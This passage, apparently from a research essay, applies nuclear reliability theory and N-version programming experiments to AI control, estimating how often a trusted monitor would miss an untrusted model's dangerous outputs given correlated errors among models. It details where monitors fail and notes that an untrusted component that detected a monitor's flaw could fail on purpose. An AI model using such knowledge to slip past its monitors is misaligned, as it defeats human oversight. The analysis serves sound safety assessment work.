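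They assumed the worst about what they didn't know by assigning all the software's failures to the type of demand on which the other channel's hardware was weakest. If that type was too rare to account for all the failures, they assigned the remainder to the type on which the hardware was next weakest, and so on. In the simplest case, the software's contribution to joint failure is at most its overall pfd multiplied by the other channel's highest pfd on any type of demand.

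The same method could work for a monitor. Suppose an untrusted model produces something dangerous on one task in a thousand, and the monitor misses 2% of dangerous outputs on most kinds of task but 30% on the worst kind. As long as that kind makes up at least a thousandth of tasks, the bound is three undetected dangerous outputs in ten thousand tasks. This is a poor result, but it doesn't require knowing where the untrusted model tends to fail.

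The bound requires that difficulty not vary within a type, and Bishop and colleagues warn that it will be too optimistic otherwise. Constant difficulty is plausible for hardware if every demand of a given type relies on the same pumps and valves, but two requests to fix a bug can differ greatly in how hard the fix is to check.

### A second component that may be perfect

Reliability theorists found a way to avoid needing the covariance in one special case. Their work started with Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, where one of them was involved in the safety assessment in the early 1990s. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the station's two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor.

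The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of software. It has many useful features, such as testing its own hardware, but nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code contained no errors. Its original target was a pfd of one in ten thousand, but the regulator later accepted one in a thousand after a study showed that the risk would still be tolerable. The secondary system does much less and doesn't depend on software. It is simple enough that somebody might reasonably claim it has no design faults.

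Littlewood and Rushby call a component perfect if it will never fail in the critical way, however long it is in use. They then ask how likely it is that the component is not perfect, a probability they write as pnp. If A is the complex component and B the simple one, the argument goes as follows:

1. On any demand, A either fails or works, and B either is perfect or isn't. The system is safe if A works, and also if B is perfect. So it can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
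2. Even then, B might happen to handle this particular demand. The argument gives no credit for that and assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. So P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
3. By the definition of conditional probability, P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).
4. The fact that B is imperfect says nothing about whether A will fail on this demand. So P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) is simply pfd(A).
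5. Therefore the system's pfd is at most pfd(A) × pnp(B).

If A has a pfd of 0.001 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system's pfd is at most one in a hundred thousand. Multiplying the two numbers is valid without assuming that failures are independent.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which holds because imperfection is a property of B as a whole, and B has it or lacks it before the demand arrives. The step would be wrong if it were about B failing on this demand, because such a failure would suggest that the demand was hard and that A was more likely to fail on it too. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains a close variant of this step with two urns. One holds a ball for every possible demand, coloured black if A fails on it. The other holds a ball for every program that B's developers might have produced,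 coloured black if the program is flawed. Drawing a ball from one urn has no effect on the draw from the other. This independence would no longer hold if A could find out that B was flawed and fail on purpose when it was.

The resulting number is easy to misread because it averages two possibilities. On the argument's pessimistic assumption, a figure of one in a hundred thousand means a 99% chance that the system never fails and a 1% chance that it fails on one demand in a thousand, as often as A does alone. Any actual power station would have one of those two systems, so however long it ran, it would either never fail or fail on about one demand in a thousand.

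The claim of perfection also needs strong support, which Littlewood and Rushby expect to come from a very simple design, a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, or preferably both. A proof alone doesn't establish perfection, because the specification may be wrong. A single failure in a final test disproves the claim, and the developers must then replace the component.

This rules out nearly any trusted monitor that is an AI model. Once anyone has seen it miss one dangerous output, its pnp is 1, and the bound becomes pfd(A) × 1, the same as with no monitor. The monitor may well be useful, but we can't use this argument to claim any safety benefit from it.

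Zhao and colleagues replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection", meaning a pfd below some very small number ε, because a long run without failures can't show whether a component is perfect or fails extremely rarely. Their example is a reactor protection system that faces about two demands a year for fifty years. It needs a pfd of about one in ten thousand to have a 99% chance of handling all hundred demands. The bound on the system's pfd gains a term of roughly ε because a quasi-perfect B can still fail.

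By the same standard, a monitor expected to check a hundred dangerous outputs while in use could miss no more than about one in ten thousand. A monitor that caught 99% of them would probably let at least one through.

### Common causes and the limit on what anyone may claim

The two-channel argument assumes that everyone has correctly identified what counts as a dangerous failure. If the engineers misunderstood that, both channels could be wrong together. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, C, for the probability that some such shared problem exists, and assume that the system then fails with certainty:

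P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(A) × P(B)

Here P(A) is the assessor's probability that A fails on a random demand, and P(B) is the assessor's probability that B is imperfect. Both exclude the shared problems covered by C. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P(A) and 10⁻² for P(B). These values give about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in fifty thousand demands, and half of that comes from C.

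The value of C follows British practice. British assessors often apply a claim limit, which is the lowest calculated failure probability they will accept, however good the evidence looks. It is usually around 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, and guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. Littlewood and Rushby think an assessor could plausibly justify a C as low as 10⁻⁷, but they keep the higher figure so that it also covers links in the assessor's beliefs about the two channels.

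With C at 10⁻⁵, improving the channels soon stops helping much. If P(A) and P(B) were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be a thousand times smaller than before, but the system's total would fall only by about half. However, Zhao and colleagues report a claimed pfd of 10⁻⁹ for the combined safety control systems of a reactor design proposed for the UK, which is ten thousand times lower than the recommended limit for common causes alone.

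Littlewood and Rushby illustrate how one problem can affect two components with the example of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of its engines stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between tanks, and the healthier one was supposed to send the commands. The computer that the system rated healthier had a fault that prevented its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The same mistaken assumption about what made a computer healthy had disabled both the main function and its monitor.

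For systems with a monitor, Littlewood and Rushby replace C with a term for the parts that the two channels share, such as sensors. They argue that good design can make this term very small, and that the A340's design was unsuitable. This dismisses the A340 case a little too easily, because its designers presumably had a reason to ignore the second alarm. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the likely reason was that the device had less information than the fuel computers and would have raised false alarms.

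A monitor can also do what its designers specified and still make things worse. In 1997, while the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls, the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor treated any roll that fast as a sign of faulty data, so it triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays for a while.

Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong concept for the match between what a monitor checks and the danger it is meant to detect. The match is better in some situations than in others, so an assessor can only estimate how reliable the match is. The same applies to an AI monitor's whole task, because nobody has an exact specification of "dangerous" that its judgement could meet perfectly.

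### Doubts about the numbers

The two-channel argument assumes that pfd(A) and pnp(B) are known. In practice, an assessor has to estimate them, which introduces a second kind of dependence.

Littlewood and Rushby explain the difference with a coin. Even someone who knows that a coin is fair can't predict the next toss, because this uncertainty is in the world. Someone who doesn't know whether the coin is fair is also uncertain about the world, and can reduce that uncertainty by tossing it many times. Step 4 rules out dependence of the first kind, but an assessor's beliefs about the two components can still be linked. If A fails in testing, for example, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so become less confident that B is perfect.

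Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers are careful or careless. If they are careful, A has a pfd of 0.0001 and B has a 0.1% chance of being imperfect. If they are careless, the figures are 0.0019 and 1.9%. The correct procedure is to multiply the two figures within each case and then average the products, which gives 1.8 in 100,000. Averaging first gives a pfd of 0.001 for A and a 1% chance of imperfection for B, and multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000. This is too low because it ignores that A and B are both worse when the developers are careless.

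Few assessors could say exactly how their beliefs about two components are linked. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) shows what an assessor can claim without knowing this. Its simplest rule is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁵, and 95% confident that B's chance of imperfection is below 10⁻², can be at least 90% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁷.

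However, the best guaranteed bound on the system's average pfd from the same beliefs is about 0.05, or one failure in twenty demands. The two results are consistent because the assessor has said nothing about what happens in the 5% of cases where a claim is wrong, so the bound has to allow for A always failing and B being flawed. If the assessor can also be certain that A's pfd is no worse than 10⁻³ and B's chance of imperfection no worse than 10⁻¹, the bound drops to 10⁻⁵. The bound here depends much more on the worst plausible value for each component than on the assessor's best estimate.

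Littlewood and Povyakalo stress that none of this applies if both components are too complex for a claim of perfection. An untrusted model and an AI monitor are such a pair, so their assessor has to deal with the covariance. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, report that research had found no simple way to put an upper limit on the correlation between two channels, so the assessor has to evaluate the pair as a whole.

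An assessor can test the system directly, but stricter requirements take many more tests. To be 99% confident that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no worse than one in a thousand, the assessor needs about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure. A pfd of one in ten thousand takes about 46,000, and one in a million takes about 4.6 million.

Recording each component's failures as well as the pair's helps a little and can give surprising results. In one of the examples from 2000, the assessor knows that the two channels fail on a demand with probabilities 0.001 and 0.0005, and runs 10,000 demands without a joint failure. If the first channel failed ten times and the second five, this is encouraging, because their failures evidently don't coincide often. If neither channel failed at all, the assessor should be more worried than before the test, because channels with those failure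 rates are more likely to produce a completely clean run if their failures fall on the same few demands.

An assessor can also combine testing with a prior judgement about dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, developed this method after talking to engineers who needed a pfd of 10⁻⁶ for a two-channel protection system. The engineers had multiplied channel pfds of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² because they thought both figures were pessimistic enough to make up for any modest dependence between the channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that this relies on pessimism about each channel to offset optimism about independence, without estimating the size of either.

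They instead ask the assessor for a probability that the channels' failures are no worse than independent. Suppose this is 90% for two channels with pfds of 0.001. For the other 10%, the method assumes the worst, that every failure of one channel is also a failure of the other. The system's pfd is then at most 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻³, or about one in ten thousand. This is the correlation formula with the doubt in place of φ, so a 10% doubt about independence gives the same figure as a correlation of 0.1.

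Testing can reduce the doubt. After 2,000 demands without a system failure, the bound improves to about one in fifty thousand, and confidence in independence or better rises from 90% to 96%. But the amount of testing needed depends heavily on the initial doubt. For channels with pfds of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, an assessor with a 10% doubt needs 43,667 failure-free demands to claim 10⁻⁶ for the pair, while one with a 1% doubt needs 1,055. Running 1,055 demands is feasible for many systems, but justifying a doubt as small as 1% would require evidence about how often components developed in this way fail together.

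## Do programs written separately fail independently?

Most of the direct evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write a program to the same specification without talking to each other. All the programs run on the same input, and a voter outputs the majority's answer. Computer scientists proposed the technique in 1978 as a software counterpart to redundant hardware. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways used a similar pair for signals around Gothenburg, where any disagreement between the programs turned the lights red.

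The expected benefit depended on an assumption that few people had checked, which was that programs written independently would also fail independently.

### 27 programmers and a million tests

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives radar echoes as points on a plane and checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor.

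The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set, because a shared set would have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared all 241 outputs from each run with those of a reference program. Any difference counted as a failure.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

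Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Faults in only one program were often slips, such as typing the wrong index into a list of coordinates. The shared faults were more like misunderstandings. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

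Programs that shared a mistake didn't always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made two of them fail on the same input only eight times. The straight-line mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on every one of those 37 inputs. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) also found apparently different mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs, because some inputs were difficult for several parts of the program. Eckhardt and Lee had built their model on this variation in difficulty.

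The students' backgrounds don't explain the result in any simple way. Each of the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined occurred at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program that shared several faults with others. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, Thomas (2026) attributes to Knight and Leveson the broader explanation that people who learned in much the same way make the same oversights. Thomas adds that language models may have a similar weakness.

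### The objections and the reply

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the technique's inventors, and several of his former students. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quoted the critics' objections and answered them one by one.

Some objections were about quality. The critics said that the programmers were students working without a common development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a program with a six-page specification was too small. A later UCLA experiment used a 64-page specification. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, although they admitted that one of those experiments may have used unusually hard inputs. Their own specification described only what the program had to do, and they argued that the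 UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which would make the programs more alike.

The critics also claimed that the UCLA experiment contradicted the result, because the 82 faults its teams removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together, and that the UCLA team never tested for independence. A NASA-led group did test for independence, using 20 programs and a development method close to UCLA's, and also rejected it.

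Mark Joseph objected that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the programs fail in the same way. If they give different wrong answers, the voter can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too, since otherwise any program could become perfectly reliable by always stopping. They are right about systems that have to keep working. But the Gothenburg signals could safely turn red, and Joseph's distinction matters a great deal for a system like that. It also matters for an AI monitor if blocking an action is safe. It seems to have made no difference in Knight and Leveson's experiment, because voting separately on each output gave identical results.

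The reply is convincing on the main point, partly because Knight and Leveson made a narrow claim. They concluded that separately written programs did not fail independently on the one problem they tested. They left open whether N-version programming was worth using, but thought engineers should not rely on it to achieve extreme reliability.

### The same experiment with AI agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. A coding agent is a language model combined with a harness, which is software that lets the model edit files and run programs. The study used five harnesses with 23 models between them. Each combination wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 configurations with one program each.

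The agents received the original specification and fifteen worked examples, as the students had. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case acceptance test. Twelve of the others produced no usable program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers. The 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs.

| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
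| Average failures per program | about 700 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | 127 | 115 |

The AI-written programs failed together 3.7 times as often as independence predicts, compared with about ten times for the students' programs. The ratio is lower mostly because one AI-written program failed 10,469 times, so it would often fail alongside another program by chance. The published counts imply that about three quarters of the 115 coincidences expected under independence involve that program. The ratio is much higher within a single language. Among the 13 Pascal programs, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, when independence predicts fewer than three. Shape of Code's recount gives somewhat different figures for each language but leads to the same conclusion.

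Programs written with different harnesses or in different languages often failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues compared every pair of programs in which both had failed at least once. Of the 158 pairs from different harnesses, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 81 of the 146 pairs in different languages. Across all pairs, including those from the same harness, there were 121 exact matches. A single group of 16 programs with identical failures would produce 120, so the agents seem to have made one common mistake and a few rare ones.

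### The wrong circle

The common mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which two of the fifteen conditions require. A program should find the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many of the faulty programs found the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

The smallest circle containing three points is the same as their circumcircle if the triangle they form has no angle larger than 90 degrees. In a flat triangle, the two circles can be very different. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the condition asks whether the points fit inside a circle of radius 6, the correct answer is yes, but a program that uses the circumcircle will answer no.

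The acceptance test was unlikely to catch this, because a fault that occurs on about 419 inputs in a million has an 8% chance of appearing in 200 random tests.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, which is fair for some of them. Two other conditions compare angles, and the specification doesn't make clear whether to measure the angle inside or outside a corner. The choice affects the result only when the program rounds, much like the students' trouble with cosines. The circle mistake is different, because the requirement that three points fit inside a circle is clear and the programs tested for something else. A clearer specification could fix the ambiguity about angles, but it wouldn't necessarily correct a mistaken belief about geometry, which the agents could bring to any specification that involved circles.

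### Redundancy without independence

Ron and colleagues then tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, with a majority vote in each. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program.

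They present this as support for Hatton (1997), *N-version design versus one good version*, which argued that redundancy can be worth paying for even if failures are linked. Hatton compared spending money on one excellent program with spending it on several ordinary ones that vote, and concluded that the second option was significantly more reliable, and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failures are expensive.

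The 1986 data partly support this. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that three of the students' programs with a majority vote would fail about 19 times less often than one program. That is a large improvement, but if the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been about 650 times, by the same arithmetic that gives 127 expected coincidences.

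But much of the gain in both experiments comes from outvoting one bad program. Without the worst of the students' programs, the average failure rate halves for single programs but hardly changes for groups of three, so the gain drops from 19 times to 11. The effect is even stronger in the 2026 data, where the program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than four fifths of the difference between the average of 387 failures for single programs and 131 for groups of three. The other 47 programs average about 173 failures each, which isn't much worse than a group of three. Voting protects well against a mistake that few programs make, but if two programs in a group use the wrong circle, they outvote the one that is right.

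Littlewood and colleagues also questioned Hatton's expectation that the benefit of voting grows as the programs get better. The students' programs broadly fit that pattern, but those in the NASA experiment did not. There, voting gained a factor of only two to five under the four operating conditions where the programs were most reliable, and factors of 12 and 64 under the other two. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell in advance which pattern a project will follow, so Hatton's advice can't be a general rule.

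AI shifts the economics in Hatton's favour by making a second or third program very cheap, but it also makes the alternative cheaper, since developers can pick the best model. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on 224 programming-contest problems, using twelve models and five languages. This helps with the main limitation of the Ron study, which used one specification and only one program from each configuration.

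On average, a program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time. A majority vote among five programs raised this to 91%, which is 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Varying the prompts had almost no effect. The best pairing of models was right 97% of the time, but the stronger model in that pairing was right 98% of the time alone.

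These figures come from contest problems that were neither very easy nor very hard, and they don't cover the largest models available. Still, they suggest a limit to Hatton's argument. Voting helps most when the programs are about equally good and nobody knows which is best. If one model is clearly better than the rest, adding the others can make the result worse.

### From voting to checking

A monitor can block a dangerous output alone, whereas a majority vote needs two of three programs to be right. So the figures for pairs of programs are more relevant to an untrusted model and its monitor than the figures for groups of three.

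Suppose two of the 48 AI-written programs ran side by side and the system stopped whenever they disagreed. There are 1,128 such pairs. In 918 of them, at least one program never failed during the million tests, so the comparison would catch every failure of the other. In 121 pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Two programs with the same mistake about a yes-or-no condition would normally give the same wrong answer, so the comparison would catch few of those failures or none. The other 89 pairs fall in between. The average share of failures caught would therefore describe almost none of the pairs, and a developer who had built one pair couldn't tell which kind they had without testing it on the rare inputs that cause failures.

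A monitor also reads the untrusted model's program instead of writing its own, which may be easier. A reviewer who knows the geometry could spot the error in the circumcircle formula by reading it, without needing an input that makes it fail. A reviewer with the same misconception would probably approve it. Neither experiment measured this, but there is some evidence elsewhere. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a study by Mi and colleagues in which one AI agent wrote code for designing circuits and another revised it. The second agent accepted the first one's errors, which the paper attributes to their similar training.

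Low correlation between two models' failures doesn't rule out this problem. Nogueira and colleagues studied a programming task on which 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, and found that most of the failures came from the same flawed approach. A reviewer who thought that approach was correct might have approved most of the 34, even though they failed on different inputs.

Correlation is even less informative here because the two models differ in ability. Suppose the strong model fails on 1% of tasks, and the weak one fails on 30%, including every task the strong one fails. The correlation between their failures is only about 0.15, but if the weak model is the monitor and misses errors on the tasks it can't do itself, it misses every error the strong model makes. In the experiments with AI-written code, stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, but this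 doesn't establish that a weak monitor would catch a strong model's errors.

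## How often do different AI models make the same mistake?

Shared mistakes are hard to find in code, because a fault may show up on only a few inputs in a million. They are easier to find in answers to questions with known answers, and researchers have now compared hundreds of AI models on such questions.

These comparisons measure two things. The correlation φ describes how often two models are wrong on the same question. The other measure is how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. A monitor that answers the question itself and compares answers misses an error only when it is also wrong and gives the same wrong answer.

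### Matching wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed the answers that 349 models gave to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and that 71 models gave to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

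Each Helm question has three wrong options, so when two models both get a question wrong, they would give the same answer a third of the time if they were guessing among those options. The average pair matched 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, and the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of those on Helm matched more often than they would have by guessing. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between them.

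In a regression, two models from the same company matched 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face than otherwise similar pairs, and two models with the same architecture matched 7.6 points more often. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they matched about 5 points more often on Hugging Face and 13.5 points more often on Helm. Sharing a company added only 2.2 points on Helm. Choosing a monitor from a different company therefore helps somewhat, but on Helm the benefit is much smaller than the effect of both models being highly accurate.

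Kim and colleagues also tried using one model as a judge, with its answers as the answer key for the others. The judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it has made the same mistake. As a result, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

A trusted monitor would therefore tend to underrate the stronger model it checks, but this doesn't make it safe, because it can still miss errors that both models make. Suppose a strong model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong and a weak judge gets 30 wrong, including 8 of those 10, and gives the same wrong answer on 5 of them. If the judge marks answers by comparing them with its own, it would score the strong model at 73% instead of 90% and still let half of its errors through.

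Matching wrong answers can be even more common in a specialised field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the vote missed a correct answer that at least one model had given.

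*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure of model similarity called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It starts with how often two models would choose the same option, right or wrong, if each sampled its answer from the probabilities it gives the options. It then subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies, and divides the result by the largest value that difference could take. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree.

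For example, two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would both be right 81% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 0.3% of the time, so they would agree on about 81.3% of questions. If two models with the same accuracy agreed on 85% of questions, their score would be (0.85 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.2.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both question sets tested. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

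In a second experiment, nine models judged free-text answers from other models without an answer key, which is closer to what a monitor does. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

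### How many votes is a panel worth?

Studies of AI judges use a correlation to report how often two models fail on the same question, which matching answers don't show. They convert this correlation into an effective number of votes, which is the number of fully independent judges that would provide as much information as the panel.

Suppose the errors of k judges each have variance σ², and every pair of judges has correlation φ. The sum of the errors then has variance kσ² from the judges individually, plus k(k − 1)φσ² from the pairs. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

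variance of the average = (σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For n independent judges, the same variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A panel of k judges is equivalent to k independent votes when φ is 0 and to one vote when φ is 1. As the panel grows, the equivalent number of votes approaches 1/φ but never exceeds it.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine judges from seven model families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had already answered each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with their majority. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same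 average correlation could raise this to at most about 2.6 votes.

For a pair with that correlation, the formula gives 2 / 1.391, or 1.44 votes. It gives 1.72 votes for the least correlated pair in the panel (0.161) and 1.25 for the most correlated (0.603).

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel as a whole was right on 72.0% of items, and its best judge was right on 71.8%. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

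The judges' shared errors don't seem to come only from ambiguous items, where the judges may share a reasonable minority reading. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, the average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty for people accounts for little of the original correlation. However, items that people find easy may still be hard for language models in general.

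*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) expanded the panel to 32 judges, using items from the same three datasets as Kohli. By the same formula, the larger panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found less correlation among weaker judges. Its main panel had ten judges, made from five small models with downloadable weights and two prompts for each, which chose the better of two responses. Their average correlation was 0.206, which made the ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. Three much stronger judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had an average correlation of 0.56, although they came from different companies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

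| Panel | Average correlation | Votes the panel is worth | Votes a pair is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine judges, sentence comparison | 0.391 | 2.18 | 1.44 |
| Kohli: nine judges, choosing the better response | 0.440 | 1.99 | 1.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues: ten weaker judges | 0.206 | 3.51 | 1.66 |
| Hossain and colleagues: three strong judges | 0.56 | 1.41 | 1.28 |
| Hossain and colleagues: three strong judges, safety dataset | 0.60 | 1.37 | 1.25 |

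The effective number of votes describes how much information a panel provides, but Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. It is an even less direct guide to monitoring, because monitoring doesn't involve voting.

Errors in the answer key also affect the figures for strong judges, and could explain part of the trend towards more similar mistakes. When the key is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is counted as making the same error. Suppose the key is wrong on 4% of two-option questions, and two judges each make independent mistakes on 4% of questions. Each judge would appear to be wrong about 8% of the time, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46 rather than zero.

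Hossain and colleagues tested for this by reversing up to 10% of the labels for their ten weaker judges, and the correlation hardly changed. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad labels made little difference. The same bad labels would matter much more for a judge that is right 92% of the time. The measured correlations among strong models are therefore probably too high, but finding out by how much would require checking the questions they were all marked wrong on.

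### How people compare

Two of the studies compare models with people, and both find that people's errors are more independent than models' errors. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three sentence datasets. Inverting the formula gives an average correlation between 0.08 and 0.16, well below the models' 0.33 to 0.39.

The comparison favours people, though, because the correct answer was whatever most of them said. If most people had made the same mistake, it would have counted as the correct answer, and models that avoided it would have been marked wrong. The human panels were also simulated by drawing answers at random from the hundred collected for each item.

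Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each give a probability for 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 after removing 154 questions whose outcomes the models seemed likely to have seen in training. For human forecasters, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research.

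A correlation of 0.77 would make three forecasters worth only 1.18 independent ones. But this measure is not the φ used for the judges, and it can be high even when forecasters have nothing in common, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Two people who know nothing, and who independently pick random probabilities between 40% and 60%, would have an error correlation of about 0.99, because both would be far too low whenever the answer was yes and far too high whenever it was no. The figure for people also comes from different questions. Spiro's result shows that a second model's forecast would rarely have corrected the first by much, but it isn't good evidence that models are several times more correlated than people.

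The same caution applies to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which examined rough numerical estimates. Errors by different small models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 estimates provided only as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not detectably more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families.

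### Pairs that share fewer errors

Some pairs of models have correlations well below these averages. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested models on 500 everyday calculations and found correlations between 0.38 and 0.65 in which problems they got right. The lowest figure is from Hossain and colleagues, who found an average correlation of only 0.07 between strong and weak judges.

A strong judge paired with a weak one is the closest match in these studies to an untrusted model and a trusted monitor. The strong judges were wrong on about 11% of questions and the weak ones on about 34%. With a correlation of 0.07 between their errors, a weak judge would be wrong on about 43% of the questions that a strong judge got wrong. It would miss those errors because each question had only two options, so both judges would have chosen the same wrong one. Another strong judge, at a correlation of 0.44, would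 miss about half.

So the weak judge would catch slightly more of the strong judge's errors than another strong judge would. But it would also object to about a third of the strong judge's correct choices, compared with about 6% for another strong judge.

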